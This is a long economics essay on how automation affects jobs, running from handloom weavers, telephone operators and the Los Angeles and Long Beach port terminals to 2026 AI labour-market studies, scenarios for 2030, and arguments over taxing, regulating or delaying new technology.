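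In handloom weaving, pay collapsed well before employment did. A weaver's weekly earnings fell from about 23 shillings in 1805 to around 8 by 1820, when Britain had only about 14,000 power looms and some 240,000 handloom weavers. Prices also fell over those years, but by much less. Duncan Bythell's *The Handloom Weavers* (1969) attributes much of the fall in pay to how easy the trade was to enter. Plain weaving was quick to learn, so the good years drew in more people than the work could support at the old rates. Judged only by the number of weavers, the trade would have looked healthy until about 1830.

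Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, think events in the textile industry probably prompted Ricardo to change his mind about machinery. They point out that weavers' real wages did not rise for decades, even as cotton became one of Britain's largest industries.

### Telephone operators

Early telephone calls went through an operator, usually a young woman, who connected the lines by hand. Between 1920 and 1940, the American telephone company AT&T installed mechanical switches in more than half of its network, which let callers dial local numbers themselves. AT&T converted cities at different times, so *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) could compare cities that had just converted with cities that had not. It used census records to see what happened to the operators and to the women who reached working age after the change.

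The number of young women working as operators dropped by more than half soon after a city switched. A decade later, the women who had been operators at the time were less likely to be working than similar women elsewhere, and those who worked were more likely to be in lower-paid occupations. Later cohorts of young women were as likely to have jobs as before. Some became typists and secretaries, for similar pay, and others took lower-paid work such as serving food.

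A city's employment figures would not have shown the harm to the operators, because younger women found other work. That outcome depended on other work being available. Offices were hiring many clerical staff for reasons that had little to do with telephones, and operating a switchboard was only one of several jobs open to a young woman. If machines had taken over typing in the same decade, the younger women might have done much worse.

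### Two container terminals in California

In 2022, two studies of automation at the same terminals in the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach reached opposite conclusions within a few weeks of each other. The terminals, TraPac in Los Angeles and Long Beach Container Terminal, had brought in driverless vehicles and automated stacking cranes. The dockworkers' union, the International Longshore and Warehouse Union, was negotiating a contract with the employers' group, the Pacific Maritime Association. Each side paid for one of the studies, according to Transport Topics' *Port Automation Hurts Economy, Says Study Funded by Longshore Union*.

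*Terminal Automation in Southern California*, which Nacht and Henry wrote for the employers, found that paid hours at the two automated terminals rose by 31.5 percent between 2015 and 2021, compared with 13.9 percent at the ports' other terminals. The count leaves out mechanics and guards. *Someone Else's Ocean*, which Flaming and Burns (2022) wrote for the union, found that automation eliminated 572 full-time jobs a year at the same two terminals in 2020 and 2021.

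Both results can come from the same records. Nacht and Henry also report that the number of containers the two terminals handled more than doubled. Suppose it exactly doubled, and call the 2015 figures 100 containers and 100 hours of work. In 2021 the terminals handled 200 containers in 131.5 hours, so each container took about a third less labour. Total hours rose by 31.5, but at the 2015 rate 200 containers would have needed 200 hours, which is 68.5 more than were worked. Flaming and Burns made the second comparison, using hours per container.

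The choice between the two depends on where the extra 100 containers would have gone without automation. If they would all have gone to ports in Canada or on the East Coast, the two California ports gained 31.5 hours. If they would all have come through Los Angeles and Long Beach anyway, the ports lost 68.5 hours. Hours stay the same if 31.5 of the 100 would have come anyway.

According to LAist's *Before The Holiday Season, Workers Here At America's Busiest Ports Are Fighting*, the union replied that the automated terminals had gained work because the other terminals had lost it. This claim has good support. UCLA Labor Center's *Automation and the Future of Dockwork at the San Pedro Bay Port* (2024) cites the union-funded study's finding that the two automated terminals' share of the ports' containers doubled, from 9 percent in 2013 to 18 percent, with most of the gain coming from the conventional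 terminals. Total traffic at the two ports also grew by more than 30 percent between 2015 and 2021, and some of that growth would surely have reached the automated terminals without new machines.

The employers' best answer is that the ports were short of capacity. Nacht and Henry argue that the ports have almost no room to expand and were losing cargo to rivals even before the pandemic. During the import surge that followed, more than 100 ships at times waited offshore. If the conventional terminals were full, they could not have taken all the containers that the automated ones handled, so some of the hours counted as lost to automation would never have been worked. This argument is stronger for 2021 than for an ordinary year.

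The figure of 572 jobs is uncertain because Transport Topics reports the same study's estimate as 535,848 hours of work a year, or only 937 hours per job, about half of a normal full-time year. The two figures may cover different periods. Either way, the estimated loss is small compared with the roughly 13,000 people who work on the docks in a typical year.

California's legislature ordered its own study in 2020, which the UCLA Labor Center published in January 2024. The center interviewed a panel that included both the union and the employers, and compared existing estimates without producing a new count of lost jobs. One estimate, from the Los Angeles County Economic Development Corporation, simulated ten years of further automation. Even with an assumed 10 percent gain in port productivity from automation, the simulation ended with 3,480 fewer jobs if machines did half of the work at risk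 and 6,450 fewer if they did 90 percent.

The UCLA researchers found little evidence for that assumption. Automated ports elsewhere had been 7 to 15 percent less productive than conventional ones, and terminal operators on the panel shared some of the union's doubts. If they are right, the terminals may be an example of so-so automation. Nacht and Henry, however, report that the automated terminals in Los Angeles and Long Beach processed containers up to twice as fast as the other terminals there.

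The UCLA study also reports that driverless vehicles displaced many drivers but gave more work to the clerks who supervise them, and that the union's 2023 contract created a new job of "automation clerk." Lashing, the dangerous work of securing containers on board, has proved hard to automate. In a US Government Accountability Office report quoted by S&P Global, people from the industry warned that terminals' gains would be lost unless trucking and warehousing also became faster.

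Automation on the docks mainly hurt newcomers, whereas automatic telephone switches had mainly hurt the operators already employed. No union dockworker lost a job in 2020 or 2021, LAist reports, because the contract guarantees members' pay whether or not there is work. The "casuals" had the most to lose. They take the shifts that members leave and may work for years before they can join the union. This difference came from the employment contract, which a regulator can read before the machines arrive.

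None of these studies measures the net effect on employment. They don't count jobs at the ports that lost cargo to Los Angeles, or jobs in shops and factories that depend on cheaper imports.

### Software in 2026

AI has made writing code much faster, but the steps around it have stayed slow. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had told its staff to double their output with AI. The developers doubled their number of pull requests, which are proposed changes that a colleague normally checks before they enter a product. The share of pull requests that the company later had to undo did not rise.

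When developers write twice as many code changes, reviewers need twice the hours to check them if each review takes as long as before. The company can hire more reviewers, give each change less attention, let AI do part of the checking, or let the queue grow. Only hiring clearly adds jobs. Experienced developers who used to write code may also spend the day reviewing it instead, which leaves headcount unchanged.

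MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found increases of up to 180 percent in coding activity but only 30 percent in software releases. If coding rose by 180 percent and releases by 30 percent, each release now involves more than twice as much coding as before. Some of the extra coding may have improved the software, and some may have produced code that is waiting for review or that nobody needed.

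Downloads did not rise in line with releases, which suggests that user demand sets a limit that faster review would not remove. If users do not want much more software, cheaper code will eventually mean fewer people making it. But downloads are a poor measure of demand for software that companies write for their own use, and customers may take longer to respond than developers did. Neither study measured how many developers had jobs.

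### Employment and AI in late 2026

AI's effects on the American labour market as a whole are still hard to find. On 14 October 2026 the Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, reported no connection between its measures of AI use and employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). Changes in the mix of occupations did not clearly follow AI's arrival either. The lab had found much the same a year earlier, in *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025).

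The evidence is more worrying for young workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used data from ADP, the largest American payroll company, to track employment by age and occupation. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, fell by 16 percent relative to less exposed occupations, after accounting for changes that affected all of a firm's workers alike. Older workers in the same occupations saw no such fall. The decline was concentrated where people use AI to replace tasks and largely absent where they use it to help with them.

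A loss of that kind could easily go unnoticed in national statistics. Suppose workers aged 22 to 25 in highly exposed occupations make up 2 percent of all employment. A 16 percent fall in their employment would reduce total employment by 0.32 percent, or by less if some of them found other work. Unemployment changes by that much for many reasons. The payroll study also measures a gap between groups, which can widen because hiring slowed in one group or picked up in the other.

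It is less certain that AI caused the gap. Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back as interest rates rose, which would have hurt young developers even without AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar pattern when they excluded technology firms, which weakens this explanation but doesn't rule it out.

In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) linked surveys about chatbot use in Denmark to official records of pay and hours in 11 exposed occupations. They found no significant effect on pay or hours in any of the occupations, and their estimates ruled out average changes of more than about 1 percent. However, the data end in 2024, before AI agents could do long tasks by themselves.

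Revelio Labs' *AI Labor Market Tracker* (2026) notes that firms may change their hiring plans before they deploy any AI tools. An employer who expects software to do junior work next year may stop recruiting now. Comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't would then miss part of the effect, because some of the firms that don't use it have already changed their hiring.

The history of telephone operators suggests looking next at what happens to young people who would have become programmers. If they are working elsewhere at similar pay, their case resembles that of the later cohorts of women. If they are unemployed or in much worse jobs, AI has reduced the number of good first jobs faster than other employers have created them. Researchers would need records that follow the same people from one occupation to another, because counting jobs in the exposed occupations can't distinguish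 between these two outcomes.

### Three scenarios for 2030

Since current data can't show where employment is heading, some economists have worked out what different assumptions would imply. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) model the American economy up to 2030. The Anthropic Institute, which belongs to the AI developer Anthropic, published the paper. The paper doesn't assign probabilities to its scenarios or offer them as predictions.

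In the model, AI affects only "cognitive" occupations, meaning management, professional, sales and office work. AI can replace workers on a task or make them more productive at it. Replaced workers look for jobs mainly in non-cognitive occupations, and unemployment rises when people lose cognitive jobs faster than they find jobs there. The scenarios differ in how many tasks AI affects, how often it replaces people, how much it raises productivity, how many new tasks appear and how hard it is to change occupation. One new task appears for every two that AI automates in the modest scenario, and no new tasks appear in the extreme one.

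| In 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks that AI affects (%) | 0 | 4 | 12 | 30 |
| GDP compared with no AI (%) | 0 | +1.6 | +8.3 | +32.4 |
| Unemployment, all workers (%) | 3.8 | 3.9 | 4.6 | 11.9 |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers (%) | 2.9 | 2.9 | 4.5 | 17.9 |
| Cognitive jobs, change since mid-2026 (%) | 0 | −0.5 | −3.9 | −21.5 |
| Cognitive wages compared with no AI (%) | 0 | +0.4 | −0.3 | −11.5 |
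| Other wages compared with no AI (%) | 0 | +1.1 | +5.9 | +33.6 |
| Labour's share of income (%) | 60.0 | 59.4 | 56.1 | 45.2 |

In the extreme scenario the economy is almost a third larger than it would have been without AI, yet workers as a group earn only 0.5 percent more. Total pay in cognitive occupations is 31 percent lower, and higher pay in other occupations makes up the difference. Nearly all the extra income goes to the owners of capital. Labour's share falls by 15 points in about four years, compared with the fall of about six points over 37 years that Autor and Salomons found.

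The wage results depend heavily on an assumption about how readily firms can add computers and other equipment. If they can do so only slowly, the average wage in the extreme scenario is 9.2 percent below its level without AI. In the main version it is 9.7 percent above, and if capital is available without limit it is 30.1 percent above. Korinek and colleagues chose the middle assumption without a direct measurement to support it.

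The model omits some things that would make outcomes worse for workers. It has no robots, so it assumes builders and electricians are safe, and their 34 percent gain in pay depends on that. It also leaves out the fall in spending when many people lose their income at once, which could eliminate more jobs. In the model, people who change occupation immediately earn the full wage of the new one, whereas research on displaced workers finds lasting losses. The model also assumes that displaced workers eventually find jobs, so it treats the extra unemployment as a delay. This means it can show how painful the transition might be, but not whether an economy with much better AI would permanently need fewer workers.

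Korinek and colleagues also asked 10,980 American adults what they expected of AI and ran the answers through the model. The median result was close to the substantial scenario, with unemployment at 4.6 percent. About 30 percent of respondents expected AI to save no time even on tasks that suit it, while 49 percent expected it to cut the time by at least half. Legislators drawn from that public would sincerely disagree about which scenario to expect.

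Late-2026 statistics can't distinguish between the scenarios, because in the model almost all of the divergence comes after 2027. Unemployment close to normal today is consistent with both a modest effect and the early years of an extreme one.

### How the level and the date change the answer

Lakkineni reviews studies of individual firms in France, Britain and the United States, which generally find that firms that automate hire more people. In industry data, employment falls where productivity rises fastest, but Autor and Salomons calculated a positive effect on employment across whole economies. All three findings can be true because an automating firm may grow at its rivals' expense, as Restrepo pointed out, while the industry's lower prices help employers in other industries.

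Paid hours rose at the automated terminals, but across the two ports they probably fell compared with what the same cargo would have needed without automation. Nobody has measured the effect on the country as a whole. A state legislator may care most about the ports and a member of Congress about the country, so they could reasonably take opposite sides on the same bill.

The date of a finding can matter as much as its level. An inquiry into the cotton trade in 1800 would have correctly found that spinning machines had been good for weavers. But that finding would have been a poor guide for a young man choosing a trade, because the next machine automated weaving. Current findings about AI could go out of date in the same way, and faster. A developer whose work has shifted from writing code to reviewing it is in the same position as a weaver in 1800 for as long as AI remains worse at reviewing.

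The effects on employment also take years to appear in full. Autor and Salomons found that employment in an industry kept adjusting for about three years after productivity rose. In Lakkineni's more recent data, the adjustment took seven or eight years. If AI follows either pattern, the systems that firms adopted in 2026 will not have their full effect on industry employment until some time between 2029 and 2034. Firms will have replaced those systems several times by then.

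## Does ignorance of the effect on jobs justify leaving an innovation alone?

If nobody can say whether driverless trucks will add or remove jobs, a legislature may conclude that it has no good reason to interfere with them. Several economists and policy institutes reason this way about AI. Their argument has four premises:

1. Regulators cannot tell in advance whether a given technology will add or remove jobs overall.
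2. Someone who cannot tell the direction cannot expect to improve on the market's choice by restricting the technology.
3. A restriction also costs later technologies that nobody can foresee.
4. Society can deal with any losses after they occur.

If all four hold, regulators should leave the innovation alone. The main statement of this view is *AI*, an essay by the Economic Innovation Group, an American policy institute. The essay opposes attempts to steer the technology toward workers. It opens with Theodore Maiman, the inventor of the laser, who in 1964 was still looking for uses for it and called it "a solution seeking a problem." If Maiman could not foresee bar-code scanners, an official is unlikely to foresee how many people a new technology will employ.

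The Economic Innovation Group grants that steering innovation might make sense if officials could identify so-so automation, which displaces workers without raising productivity much. To do so, they would need to know whether a tool will help workers or replace them, how much it will raise productivity, and whether that gain will create jobs at the firm or among its suppliers and customers. They would also need to know which later inventions depend on the tool. One AI tool can correct a marketing worker's draft or write the whole campaign, so even whether it replaces workers may not be settled until people start using it.

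Much of the background comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who in 1945 described the economic problem as one of using "knowledge which is not given to anyone in totality," as quoted in Hurwitz and Manne's *Regulating into Uncertainty*. A freight manager knows which routes run half empty, and a driver knows which warehouse is slow to unload. Prices let people act on such knowledge without anyone collecting it. When diesel becomes scarce, its price rises and thousands of firms cut their mileage, whether or not they know about the shortage. A planner who wanted to order the same cuts would need all the facts at once. This is known as the knowledge problem, and AEI's *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026) applies it directly to governments that want to choose among AI technologies.

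A related school advocates "permissionless innovation." *Artificial Intelligence and Public Policy* (Thierer, Castillo O'Sullivan and Russell, 2017) defines this as allowing experiments with new technologies by default, unless someone makes a compelling case that an invention will do serious harm. Its model is American internet policy in the 1990s. This rule puts the burden of proof on the regulator, and when the effect on jobs is unknown, the side with the burden of proof loses. A legislature that required innovators to prove that their trucks would not harm employment would keep the trucks off the road on the same evidence. The argument therefore has to justify the default itself, using its premises about markets, later inventions and repairing losses.

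### Can officials recognise a technology that hurts workers?

In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) think officials can know enough to encourage some kinds of AI over others. They call a technology pro-worker if it makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. They distinguish five kinds of technology: those that make workers better at their present tasks, those that improve existing machines, those that automate tasks, those that let less expert workers do experts' tasks, and those that create new tasks. Only the last kind is pro-worker in every case.

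They illustrate this with three imaginary tools for aircraft mechanics, a trade with 161,000 American workers and median pay of $79,000 in 2024. The first uses cameras and sensors on a hard hat to guide an untrained person through a repair. It would lower mechanics' pay even if airlines hired more of them, because airlines would no longer need to pay for training. The second recommends tests and repairs to trained mechanics, which makes them more capable but also lets novices compete with veterans. The third teaches aircraft mechanics to maintain spacecraft, a field with hardly any existing workers to undercut.

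An official who read the design of the hard-hat tool could predict fairly well how it would affect mechanics' pay. This is an exception to the knowledge problem, but only for the pay of one trade. The design doesn't show how many jobs cheaper flights would create, so the premise that the effect on total employment is unknown still holds.

Even local effects are harder to predict with real products. Acemoglu and colleagues describe Empowerment Companion, an AI assistant that gives cleaners instructions and checks their work by camera, and Amazon Flex, an app through which Amazon hires, monitors and dismisses delivery drivers. They think the assistant could be pro-worker and the app is the opposite, but guess that the technology differs little. The difference is in what the employer wants, and they admit they have "no means to forecast which model will win out." An official who approved the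 assistant could not rule out employers using it to watch people more closely. A rule about monitoring would be easier to apply than one about which software is good for workers.

Gans, in *WTF is pro-Worker AI*, objects to Acemoglu and colleagues' definition of "pro-worker". Expertise pays well partly because it is scarce, so a tool that spreads it will often lower the pay for it. Universal schooling lowered the pay for reading and writing, yet hardly anyone would call schooling bad for workers. Acemoglu and colleagues would have to say that its effects were mixed. That answer is defensible if "pro-worker" means that no worker loses, but then very few technologies qualify, and a government that promoted only those would pass over some that help most workers. Gans wants advocates to identify a market failure before they propose a remedy, as economists did with pollution that nobody paid for.

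AEI adds cases in which the obvious forecast was wrong. Cash machines made bank branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches and moved tellers into customer service. Spreadsheets created careers in financial analysis. These cases are good reasons to distrust forecasts of total employment, but people remember them because they turned out well, so they cannot show how often an apparent threat to a trade proves harmless. Anyone who predicted that mechanical switches would hurt telephone operators, or that power looms would hurt handloom weavers, was right.

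One way around the problem is to let firms judge which technologies are worth adopting. *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo 2020) considers a tax of about 10 percent on capital that takes over workers' tasks. Firms would then automate a task only if doing so cut its cost by more than about 10 percent, so the tax would discourage so-so automation without officials having to identify it. In the paper's model, the tax raises employment by 1.14 percent when other taxes stay the same.

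The labour economist Lawrence Katz, whose comment accompanies the paper, doubts that tax officials could apply it. They would have to decide which software replaces workers and which helps them, and firms would relabel their purchases to get the lower rate. Katz adds that officials might reasonably class driverless trucks as so-so automation, yet the trucks could lead to new roads and depots, let growers sell perishable food much farther away and create more short-haul jobs.

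Katz cites French research in which automation raised employment in industries that faced international competition but not in others. A tax on automation could therefore destroy jobs in an exporting industry by making it less competitive. But officials can use trade statistics to check in advance how much foreign competition an industry faces. Domestic trucking faces little, so the French research gives little reason to expect trucking companies to hire more people once they automate.

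### Is the market's choice neutral?

The premise that an ignorant regulator cannot improve on the market is sound for someone who cares only about the total number of jobs and thinks a gain and a loss equally likely. Suppose driverless trucks are equally likely to add or remove 100,000 jobs. A ban would then be a mistake, because it would give up cheaper freight and, on average, leave employment unchanged.

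The calculation assumes even odds, but a legislator who has no idea whether jobs will rise or fall doesn't know that the average effect is zero. The calculation also treats all jobs alike, whereas the legislator knows that long-haul drivers will lose work whether total employment rises or falls.

Leicht and Ball (2026) argue in *Betting on Humans* that nobody knows which industries, age groups or levels of seniority AI will affect in practice. Yet they single out junior office workers as a group for whom governments should prepare help, because theory and early data both point to them. That seems right for a technology as general as AI. The likely losers are less certain than with trucks, but officials still have grounds for preparing help for some groups before others.

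Hayek's argument is also limited to the knowledge that prices carry. A freight company sees what drivers and software cost, but the price of the software doesn't include the unemployment benefits that the state will pay or the years a driver may spend in worse-paid work. Acemoglu and colleagues add that some firms automate to gain bargaining power. Suppose a firm produces $100 of value, with $40 going to workers and $60 to owners. A machine that lowers the total to $95 but cuts the workers' part to $30 still leaves the owners with $65. They cite evidence that firms aim automation at tasks whose workers earn more than they could elsewhere.

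Acemoglu and colleagues also blame the habits of the AI industry. Leading firms know how to build and sell automation, start-ups build what those firms might buy, and many researchers see a machine that can do everything as the highest goal. This part of the case is weaker because, as they acknowledge, there are no authoritative estimates of how much AI investment goes into automation, so they rely on anecdotes and their own informal assessment. Helpful tools could also be less profitable, a possibility they mention but doubt.

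In some sectors the government cannot leave the choice to the market because it is the main customer. Public insurance programmes paid 43 percent of the $4.9 trillion that Americans spent on health care in 2023, and governments fund 92 percent of spending on schools. A 2009 law that rewarded hospitals for keeping electronic records, and penalised those that did not, helped raise their use from about 10 percent of hospitals to nearly all within a decade. Acemoglu and colleagues want officials to use the same power to buy tools that support nurses and teachers. This example shows that a large buyer can speed up adoption, but not that it can pick tools that are good for workers. Still, a school system has to decide whether to buy software, and either decision affects teachers.

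In July 2026, Acemoglu's *Automation Led to Economic Misery. AI Doesn’t Have To* repeated the case for redirecting AI. Hundreds of economists and AI leaders also called that month for the "incentives, guardrails, and institutions needed to steer AI," according to Hashim's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic*.

### Do taxes already favour machines?

Taxes are the most measurable of the things that may tilt the market's choice between labour and machines. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo find that the gap between tax rates on the two has widened. They estimate that the effective rate on equipment and software fell from about 20 percent in 2000 to 10 percent in the 2010s and 5 percent after the 2017 tax law, while the rate on labour was at least 25.5 percent.

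Suppose a driver costs a company $100 a day, keeps $74.50 after tax and would not work for less. Software that does the job costs $90 a day. The company saves $10 by switching, but the treasury loses $25.50 in tax. If the driver then stays out of work, the country has spent $90 to replace work that the driver would have done for $74.50, so it is $15.50 worse off. If the driver instead moves to another job worth $100 a day, the country is $10 better off. The harm from the tax gap therefore depends on how many displaced workers stop working.

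In the paper's model, the best tax rates are about 18 percent on labour and 27 percent on capital, nearly the reverse of actual policy. Adopting them would raise employment by 4 percent and reduce the range of automated tasks by about 4 percent. Welfare would rise by much less, the equivalent of 0.38 percent of consumption, partly because people who work more give up time they also value.

The disputed gap between taxes on machines and taxes on wages has probably widened since. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Marginal Effective Tax Rates* (2025), the 2025 tax law cut the rate on companies' new investments in equipment from 10.8 to 3.3 percent, and the rate on packaged software from 20.2 to 1.8 percent. These rates measure the share of an investment's lifetime return that goes to taxes. The rate on firm-specific training is also 1.8 percent, so the law treats training a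 worker and buying software alike.

Michel (2026), in *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas*, argues that there is no gap worth correcting between how workers and machines are taxed. A company deducts wages from its taxable income in the year it pays them. Letting it deduct the full price of a machine immediately, known as expensing, treats the machine the same way. Employers pay payroll tax on workers and not on machines, but economists generally think workers bear that tax through lower pay, so it need not make hiring more expensive. The top federal tax rates on wages and corporate profits are also similar. Wages are taxed at up to 40.8 percent and profits at up to about 40 percent, since a company pays 21 percent and its shareholders pay up to 23.8 percent on the rest.

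Michel is right about deductions. The point about payroll tax is less damaging than it looks, because the harm in the driver example comes from the $25.50 gap between what the work costs and what the driver keeps, which is the same whether the employer or the driver bears the tax. The top rates are also a poor guide to whether a firm will buy one more machine. Watson, in *Increasing the Tax Burden on Capital Investment and Automation Hurts Workers*, defends expensing on the ground that it reduces to zero the tax on an investment that only just breaks even. So-so automation consists largely of such investments.

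A more serious doubt is how strongly people respond to taxes. The model assumes that savers supply capital about as flexibly as workers supply labour, with an elasticity of 0.65 for capital and 0.7 for labour. Eric Zwick, who also commented on the paper, cites estimates of 6 to 14 for capital. If those are more accurate, a high tax would drive away much of the capital that makes workers productive, and the best rate on capital could be well below 27 percent. So the evidence is good that the last machine a firm buys is taxed less than the last worker it hires, but much weaker on how far the law should close the gap.

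A legislature can narrow the gap between taxes on payrolls and taxes on investment in AI without forecasting jobs. Leicht and Ball oppose bans on automation, but they would shift part of the tax burden from payrolls to AI investment without raising total revenue. PYMNTS reports that the economist Erik Brynjolfsson also suggests correcting the imbalance before taxing computing power. The Reason Foundation's *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer* argues that too little is known about a future with much less human work to rewrite the tax code for it now. That is a fair objection to a tax designed for mass unemployment, but a legislature can use current tax rates as the basis for correcting a gap that already exists.

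### What a restriction might prevent

The Economic Innovation Group uses the telephone to show how restricting one innovation could delay later ones. Mechanical switches put operators out of work, but they also led to the digital switches that modern telecommunications depend on. If the government had stopped mechanical switches, digital ones might have arrived much later.

History gives some support to the premise that officials cannot foresee which jobs an innovation will create. According to Autor and colleagues, more than six in ten American workers in 2018 had specialities that did not exist in 1940. No official in 1940 could have listed those jobs, let alone protected the inventions that would create them. But the workers who benefited changed over time. Until about 1980, new work appeared in much the same occupations as existing work. Afterwards, automation mainly displaced production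 and office workers, while much of the new work went to professionals, technicians and managers. A factory worker without a degree could lose a job to one invention and not qualify for the jobs created by the next.

The harm a restriction does also depends on how strict it is. Even with no law slowing it down, AT&T took two decades to put mechanical switches in half its network, and digital switches still followed. A law that slowed the conversion somewhat would probably not have prevented digital switches, but a national ban might have. A state tax on driverless miles is closer to such a law than to a ban, because developers can keep improving driverless trucks elsewhere.

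Leicht and Ball describe how job protection can do more lasting damage. Suppose a company wants to hire 100 people for a new division that has a one in five chance of success. If dismissing them would cost $50,000 each, failure would cost an extra $5 million. The expected extra cost is therefore $4 million, which will deter some companies from starting. Leicht and Ball cite research by the economist Philippe Aghion and others which finds that strict employment protection, as in much of Europe, reduces innovation and the founding of new firms.

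Yet harms that a government fails to prevent can also grow. Acemoglu and colleagues cite studies that link concentrated job losses to early deaths, family breakdown and drug abuse, which may outlast the original shock. A company that stops training beginners saves money now, but if its competitors do the same, the trade may be short of experienced people ten years later. Inventions can also be lost without a ban, because engineers who spend years on automation are not developing tools that would create new tasks, and this loss is as hard to see as the loss of inventions that a ban prevents.

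If the effect of today's technology on jobs is unpredictable, so is the effect of the technologies that follow it. Later inventions may make people healthier or richer, and the Economic Innovation Group rightly mentions better cancer screening and faster drug discovery as benefits of AI. These benefits are reasons to be reluctant to restrict AI, but they don't show that a restriction would reduce employment in the long run.

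### Can help come afterwards?

Thierer and colleagues say that problems, "if they develop at all, can be addressed later." This is often true of a faulty product that a company can recall or repair, but a lost career is harder to restore. Telephone operators and handloom weavers found this even while the number of jobs for other people was growing.

Leicht and Ball observe that American workers thought the policies meant to help them with job losses from globalisation had failed, and warn that slightly improved versions will not satisfy voters. They are sceptical of most retraining, though they think programmes designed with local employers have done better. Workers' opinions affect whether a legislature can credibly promise help later in return for accepting an innovation now, even though they do not measure what the programmes achieved.

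Delay also makes help harder to deliver. Before driverless trucks arrive, the drivers have employers, payroll records and perhaps a union. Five years later, many will have moved away, retired or taken other jobs, and officials will have to argue over who lost work to software and who left for other reasons. The pay guarantee helped California's union dockworkers because they had it before the machines arrived.

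How a government pays for late help also matters. Raising payroll taxes to support displaced workers widens the gap between what an employer pays for a worker and what the worker takes home, which gives firms another reason to automate.

### Who would shape the rules?

A government that could identify harmful technologies might still write bad rules for them. The Economic Innovation Group warns of regulatory capture, in which regulated firms shape the rules for their own benefit. Frontier AI takes so much computing power, data and expensive talent that few firms can build it, and those firms know far more about it than officials do. If the goal is as vague as making AI good for workers, a large developer can propose a definition that its own products meet, along with reporting and audit requirements that a start-up cannot afford. Disagreement among economists about what "pro-worker" means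 makes this easier.

Workers can also shape rules to benefit themselves. Acemoglu and colleagues note that the American Medical Association, which represents doctors, has for decades opposed letting nurse practitioners do more of the work they can handle. If AI enables nurses to do even more, a rule that reserves tasks for doctors in the name of protecting workers would raise the price of care and keep nurses out of better jobs.

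Large firms also gain when there are no rules. A company that dominates a market can use its position to decide which tools start-ups build, and can buy the start-ups that succeed. AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* describes an aggressive campaign to present AI regulation as bureaucracy that stifles innovation. In The American Prospect, a congressman who wants to tax AI complains that the only major AI proposal to advance in that Congress was a failed attempt to stop states from regulating the industry. A national ban on state rules is also a legal decision that lobbyists can influence.

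Companies' requests are an unreliable guide to whether governments should regulate. OpenAI has suggested that governments consider taxes related to automated labour, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive*. That could be a sincere concession, or an attempt to influence a tax the company expects anyway. The risk of regulatory capture is a better argument against vague rules that an agency applies product by product than against regulation in general. A change in the payroll tax rate gives a developer less to negotiate over than a requirement to prove that its software is good for workers. Firms would still lobby over the rate, and Katz's warning about relabelling applies to any tax that treats some kinds of software differently.

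### Bans, favourites and help for workers

The argument for restraint is convincing when governments would ban or promote a technology because of the number of jobs they expect it to create or destroy. Such a policy relies on a forecast that nobody can make well, and a mistake could prevent useful inventions. Legislators should vote against a tax on driverless trucks if the only reason for it is a prediction that total employment will otherwise fall.

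Uncertainty about the total number of jobs does not justify refusing to help drivers. Drivers will lose work whether the total rises or falls, and supporting them while they find new jobs does not require a forecast of the total. Many advocates of restraint agree. AEI supports education, training and stronger safety nets, and the Economic Innovation Group recommends "policies that would be a good idea either way."

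## Is it better to wait for evidence or to learn from use?

A legislature that cannot predict how driverless trucks will affect jobs may want to wait for more evidence. It can keep the trucks off the road in the meantime, or it can let them run and postpone any rule about them. The better choice depends on which decision is harder to reverse, and on whether anyone can learn how the trucks affect jobs without using them.

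### The value of keeping a choice open

Suppose a state is deciding whether to let freight companies rebuild their depots for driverless trucks, and nobody could afford to change the depots back. Rebuilding would be worth $10 million to the state over the first five years. After that, it would either bring another $60 million or cost $40 million, with equal chances. On average, rebuilding now is worth $20 million, which is the first $10 million plus half of $60 million minus half of $40 million.

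If the state waits five years and learns nothing, it gives up the first $10 million and faces the same gamble, worth $10 million. But if it learns by then which outcome to expect, it can allow the rebuilding only in the good case. Waiting is then worth half of $60 million, or $30 million, which is more than rebuilding now.

The information adds $20 million to the value of waiting. Economists call this gain quasi-option value. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) introduced the concept for decisions about developing wild land. The gain is zero if companies can cheaply rebuild the depots for drivers, if no information arrives, or if the state would do the same thing whatever it learned.

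Delay can still be the wrong choice. If the first five years were worth $25 million, rebuilding at once would be worth $35 million and waiting $30 million. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) make the same point in *Quasi-Option Value*, defending the concept against its critics. Someone who ignores future information will undervalue waiting, but an irreversible step can be right even when the value of that information is correctly counted.

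### Rules and technologies can both be hard to undo

The same reasoning can favour delaying regulation. In *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, Pindyck (2001) gives the example of a government that can spend $2 billion to end a pollutant's emissions permanently. In ten years it will learn whether the damage per ton is 50% lower or 50% higher than today's estimate, with equal chances of each. On the average estimate, the policy is worth $0.5 billion more than it costs, so a conventional analysis would favour adopting it at once. But waiting is worth $87 million more than acting now, because there is an even chance that the damage will prove too low to justify the spending.

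That result assumes that 2 percent of the pollutant disappears each year. If only 1 percent disappears, the pollution emitted during the delay lasts longer, and acting at once is $162 million better than waiting. So irreversible damage is a reason to act at once, even though irreversible spending on a policy is a reason to wait.

Both kinds of irreversibility apply to driverless trucks. A limit on driverless miles may push developers to move permanently to another state, while unlimited use may lead drivers to retire and driving schools to close. A legislature therefore needs a reason beyond uncertainty to delay either the trucks or the rules.

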